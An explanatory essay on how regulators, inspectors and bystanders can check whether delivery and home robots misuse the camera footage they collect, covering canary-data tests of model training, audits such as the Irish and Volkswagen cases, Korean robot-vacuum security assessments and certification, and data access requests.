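Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the approach is statistically unsound. To make a convincing case, an accuser must know how often the test would flag a picture if the model had not been trained on it. That requires an otherwise identical model trained without the picture, which outsiders can't produce because they don't know what else is in the training set and can't afford to retrain a large model.

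Researchers describe three sounder methods: planting special test data (canaries), watermarking data before the company collects it, and getting the model to reproduce training data. Canaries suit robots best. Inspectors could generate 1,000 random patterns, pick one at random, print it on a jacket and have a volunteer wear it past the company's robots for a month. Later they would measure how strongly the company's model responds to each of the 1,000 patterns. If the model had never trained on the footage, the chosen pattern would get the strongest response only one time in 1,000.

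This test requires access to the model, which a delivery company has no reason to offer, so in practice a regulator would have to order it. A few sightings of one jacket may also leave no measurable trace in a model trained on millions of pictures. The test can therefore reveal that a company misused footage, but a negative result doesn't rule out misuse.

A regulator that establishes misuse can act on it. South Korea's PIPC, for example, has ordered a company to destroy an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. Being able to check is becoming more important there. In May 2026 the delivery-robot maker Neubility got permission to train on unblurred video under a regulatory sandbox, a supervised exemption from the normal rules, according to Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Robots to Train With Unaltered Footage, Boosting Autonomous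 Driving Safety*. The PIPC's 2024 guide allows such exemptions only if the company follows all of the commission's safety measures, so somebody has to verify that it does.

### Audits and certificates

Regulators, unlike other outsiders, can enter server rooms and question staff. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) describes one such audit in its decision on cameras run by Waterford City and County Council. The inspectors sent a questionnaire in June 2018 and visited in February and March 2019. They met officials, including the council's data protection officer, and looked at a server room, recording equipment and cameras in places such as a nature park. The decision is dated October 2020, 28 months after the questionnaire. A delivery robot's software could change dozens of times in that period, though a fixed camera may not change much.

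The regulator of the German state of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over research drives for a driver-assistance system, as it announced in LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022). The case began with a police stop rather than an audit. Austrian police stopped the test car near Salzburg in 2019 because they noticed unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras, according to Orrick's *EU Enforcement Update* (2022).

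DataGuidance lists the four violations: the car lacked signs about the filming, Volkswagen had no data-processing contract with the company that carried out the drives, it had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand, and its records didn't explain its security measures. All four concern notices and paperwork, rather than what bystanders would most like to know, which is whether the cameras recorded too much and how long the video was kept.

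South Korea has tested home robots more directly. Two government agencies checked six robot vacuums against 40 security criteria and published the results in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Security Vulnerabilities Found in Cameras of Chinese Robot Vacuums*. The flaws they found could expose photographs of people's homes or let outsiders turn on the camera, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Internet and Security Agency and Consumer Agency released security assessment findings* (2025). Samsung's and LG's vacuums did relatively well. Because the agencies named the brands, buyers could act on the results. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) had separately begun inspecting how vacuum makers collect and use personal data, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission to Conduct Inspection on Robot Vacuum Cleaners*.

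Korea also certifies products. In 2024 a Samsung robot vacuum passed the PIPC's privacy-by-design scheme, which has 71 inspection items in four areas, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Obtains First Government Certification for Personal Data Protection*. In 2025 the commission extended the scheme to domestic robots, and four large manufacturers applied (MLex, 2025). Applying is voluntary, so buyers learn little from the scheme about companies that don't apply. A certificate would be more useful if it listed the fingerprint of the software the inspectors tested, because attestation could then show whether a robot in someone's home still runs that version.

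Delivery operators give outsiders less evidence. Serve Robotics' privacy notice lists regular security assessments and audits among its safeguards, but it includes no results and names no auditor. A company's own security audit would also mainly examine whether intruders can get in, rather than whether the company records too much.

### Asking for your own footage

Where the law gives them the right, bystanders can check an operator by asking what it holds about them. A bystander who asks has to tell the company who she is, which it may not have known, and when and where the robot may have recorded her. Serve mentions "enhanced verification" for requests about robot data but doesn't explain what it involves. Without some verification, a stalker could ask for someone else's footage, but the process can leave the company with more information about a bystander than the robot collected.

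The robot could reduce this problem by displaying a random code that changes every minute. A passer-by who photographs the code can later prove that they were there without giving a name. Other people nearby could photograph the same code, so the operator should say only whether it still holds video from that minute, for what purpose and until what date, and should not send the video.

Volunteers can also use access requests to test an operator. They would walk past a robot at recorded times, ask for their data a week later and again after the retention period, and compare the answers with the operator's published policy. If the operator sends a volunteer a sharp picture that its policy says it never keeps, it has broken that policy. If it replies that it holds nothing, the volunteers learn less, because a company that can't find someone in its video may give the same answer as one that has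 deleted the video.
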